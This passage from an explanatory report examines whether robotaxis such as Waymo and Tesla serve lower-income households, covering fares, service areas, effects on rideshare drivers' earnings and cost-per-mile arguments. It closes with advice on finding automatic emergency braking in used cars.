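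Tesla's fare is much lower but shows little about what driverless rides cost to provide. Its Bay Area cars still carried a human safety monitor, and Tesla may have been charging less than its costs to win customers. It had about 156 cars there, to Waymo's roughly 1,000, and its passengers waited 15 minutes on average.

For people who already take taxis, a Waymo ride cost only $2.22 more than an Uber ride. Robotaxis can therefore be useful to a household without a car for an occasional trip to a clinic or supermarket, but they are too expensive to replace a car that someone drives to work every day.

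### Are lower-income districts served?

Nobody outside the robotaxi companies and their regulators can tell how many rides start or end in poorer neighborhoods. Waymo's latest California filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five counties, but the trip counts for each tract are hidden in the public version. Hubbard notes that a tract's inclusion in the list means Waymo reports on its service there, which doesn't show that anyone rode there.

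Service maps only partly show whether lower-income households can use robotaxis. In August, Waymo's Los Angeles area covered 120 square miles from Santa Monica to Echo Park, according to the Daily Trojan's *USC finds new trends in Waymo data* (2026). It included poorer districts near downtown but not East Los Angeles. The October expansion went down the coast, through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance. Manhattan Beach is one of the richest cities in the county, and a company that needs frequent, profitable rides has good reason to start in such places. Ofir (2026), in *AVs Can Do More Than Just Serve People*, complains that the industry "prioritizes hype instead of mobility equity". Even inside the service area, robotaxis are of little use to people who can't afford $20 for a ride.

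Robotaxis may also take income from people who drive for a living. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by Gridwise, which collects data on such drivers. The timing doesn't prove that Waymo was the cause, since other things may have changed too. But if it was, some lower-income car owners are losing income to a service that mostly benefits others.

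### Could poorer households gain the most?

*Road safety, health inequity and the imminence of autonomous vehicles*, a *Nature Machine Intelligence* article republished by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that autonomous vehicles could reduce health inequity. Poorer people are more likely to die in crashes, partly because their cars are older, so a technology that prevented most crashes would help them most. But they would benefit only if using it cost no more than their current transport, and the article doubts that any of the three usual ways of achieving this would work.

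The first is mass production. The article estimates that even at scale, the hardware for a driverless car would cost three times as much as the cars lower-income households now use. Current prices are consistent with that estimate. Tesla's Cybercab costs $29,990 before its monthly fee, nearly five times as much as the $6,400 sedan.

The second option is sharing cars through robotaxi services. The article argues that removing the driver would save less than people expect, because fares depend mainly on how well a company matches cars with riders and regulators will still require human oversight. California's data support the point about matching. Waymo's cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, so each paid mile required almost two miles of driving. To match the old sedan's cost of 60 cents per mile, Waymo would have to run its cars for about 31 cents per mile driven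 and make no profit. The point about oversight looks weaker, because Waymo's remote staff helped its cars only about four times per 100 rides, which takes far less labor than a driver in every car.

Finally, strangers could share rides, but two passengers splitting Waymo's average fare would each still pay about $2.30 a mile, almost four times the cost of the old car. The article adds that pooled rides take longer and arrive less predictably, which is a serious problem for workers whose employers penalize lateness.

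These objections are about price, which can fall. For the many poor households that don't own a car, Uber and Lyft fares could also be a more relevant price for robotaxis to match than the cost of an old car. People who never ride in robotaxis may also benefit if robotaxis are less likely than human drivers to hit them, though only on the streets where robotaxis operate.

### Ratings and advice for used-car buyers

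A household buying a used car can sometimes get automatic emergency braking (AEB) by choosing a different model at a similar price. Toyota made AEB standard on every Corolla from model year 2017, while Honda did not make it standard on the Civic until 2019. A 2018 Corolla will therefore have AEB, but a 2018 Civic will have it only if the first buyer chose it.

Used-car ratings make such differences easier to find. In Australia and New Zealand, Monash University's crash researchers use police records of real crashes to rate how well used models protected their drivers. In the United States, IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports publish a list of recommended used vehicles for teenagers, with prices, which any family can use. But model-level ratings don't show whether a particular car has an option. To find out, a buyer can enter the car's identification number in NHTSA's free lookup tool,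 which sometimes lists driver assistance, or ask a dealer for the original equipment list. On a test drive, the buyer can look for a camera behind the mirror, an AEB setting in the menu and a warning light that stays on. If the windshield is new, it is worth asking for proof that the camera was calibrated.

Advice to look for automatic emergency braking (AEB) is less useful to the poorest buyers, because few cars at $6,400 have it. At that price it makes more sense to look for good crash-test results and stability control, which every car from model year 2012 onward has. Dealers must already put a federal Buyers Guide in the window of each used car, mainly to explain its warranty. Regulators could add a line stating whether the car has AEB. This would take dealers a few minutes per car, but it would not cover private sales, which include many of the oldest cars.

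Like vouchers for used cars, better information mostly changes who gets the existing equipment. But it could also raise the resale value of equipped cars, giving new-car buyers more reason to choose safety features that are still optional.
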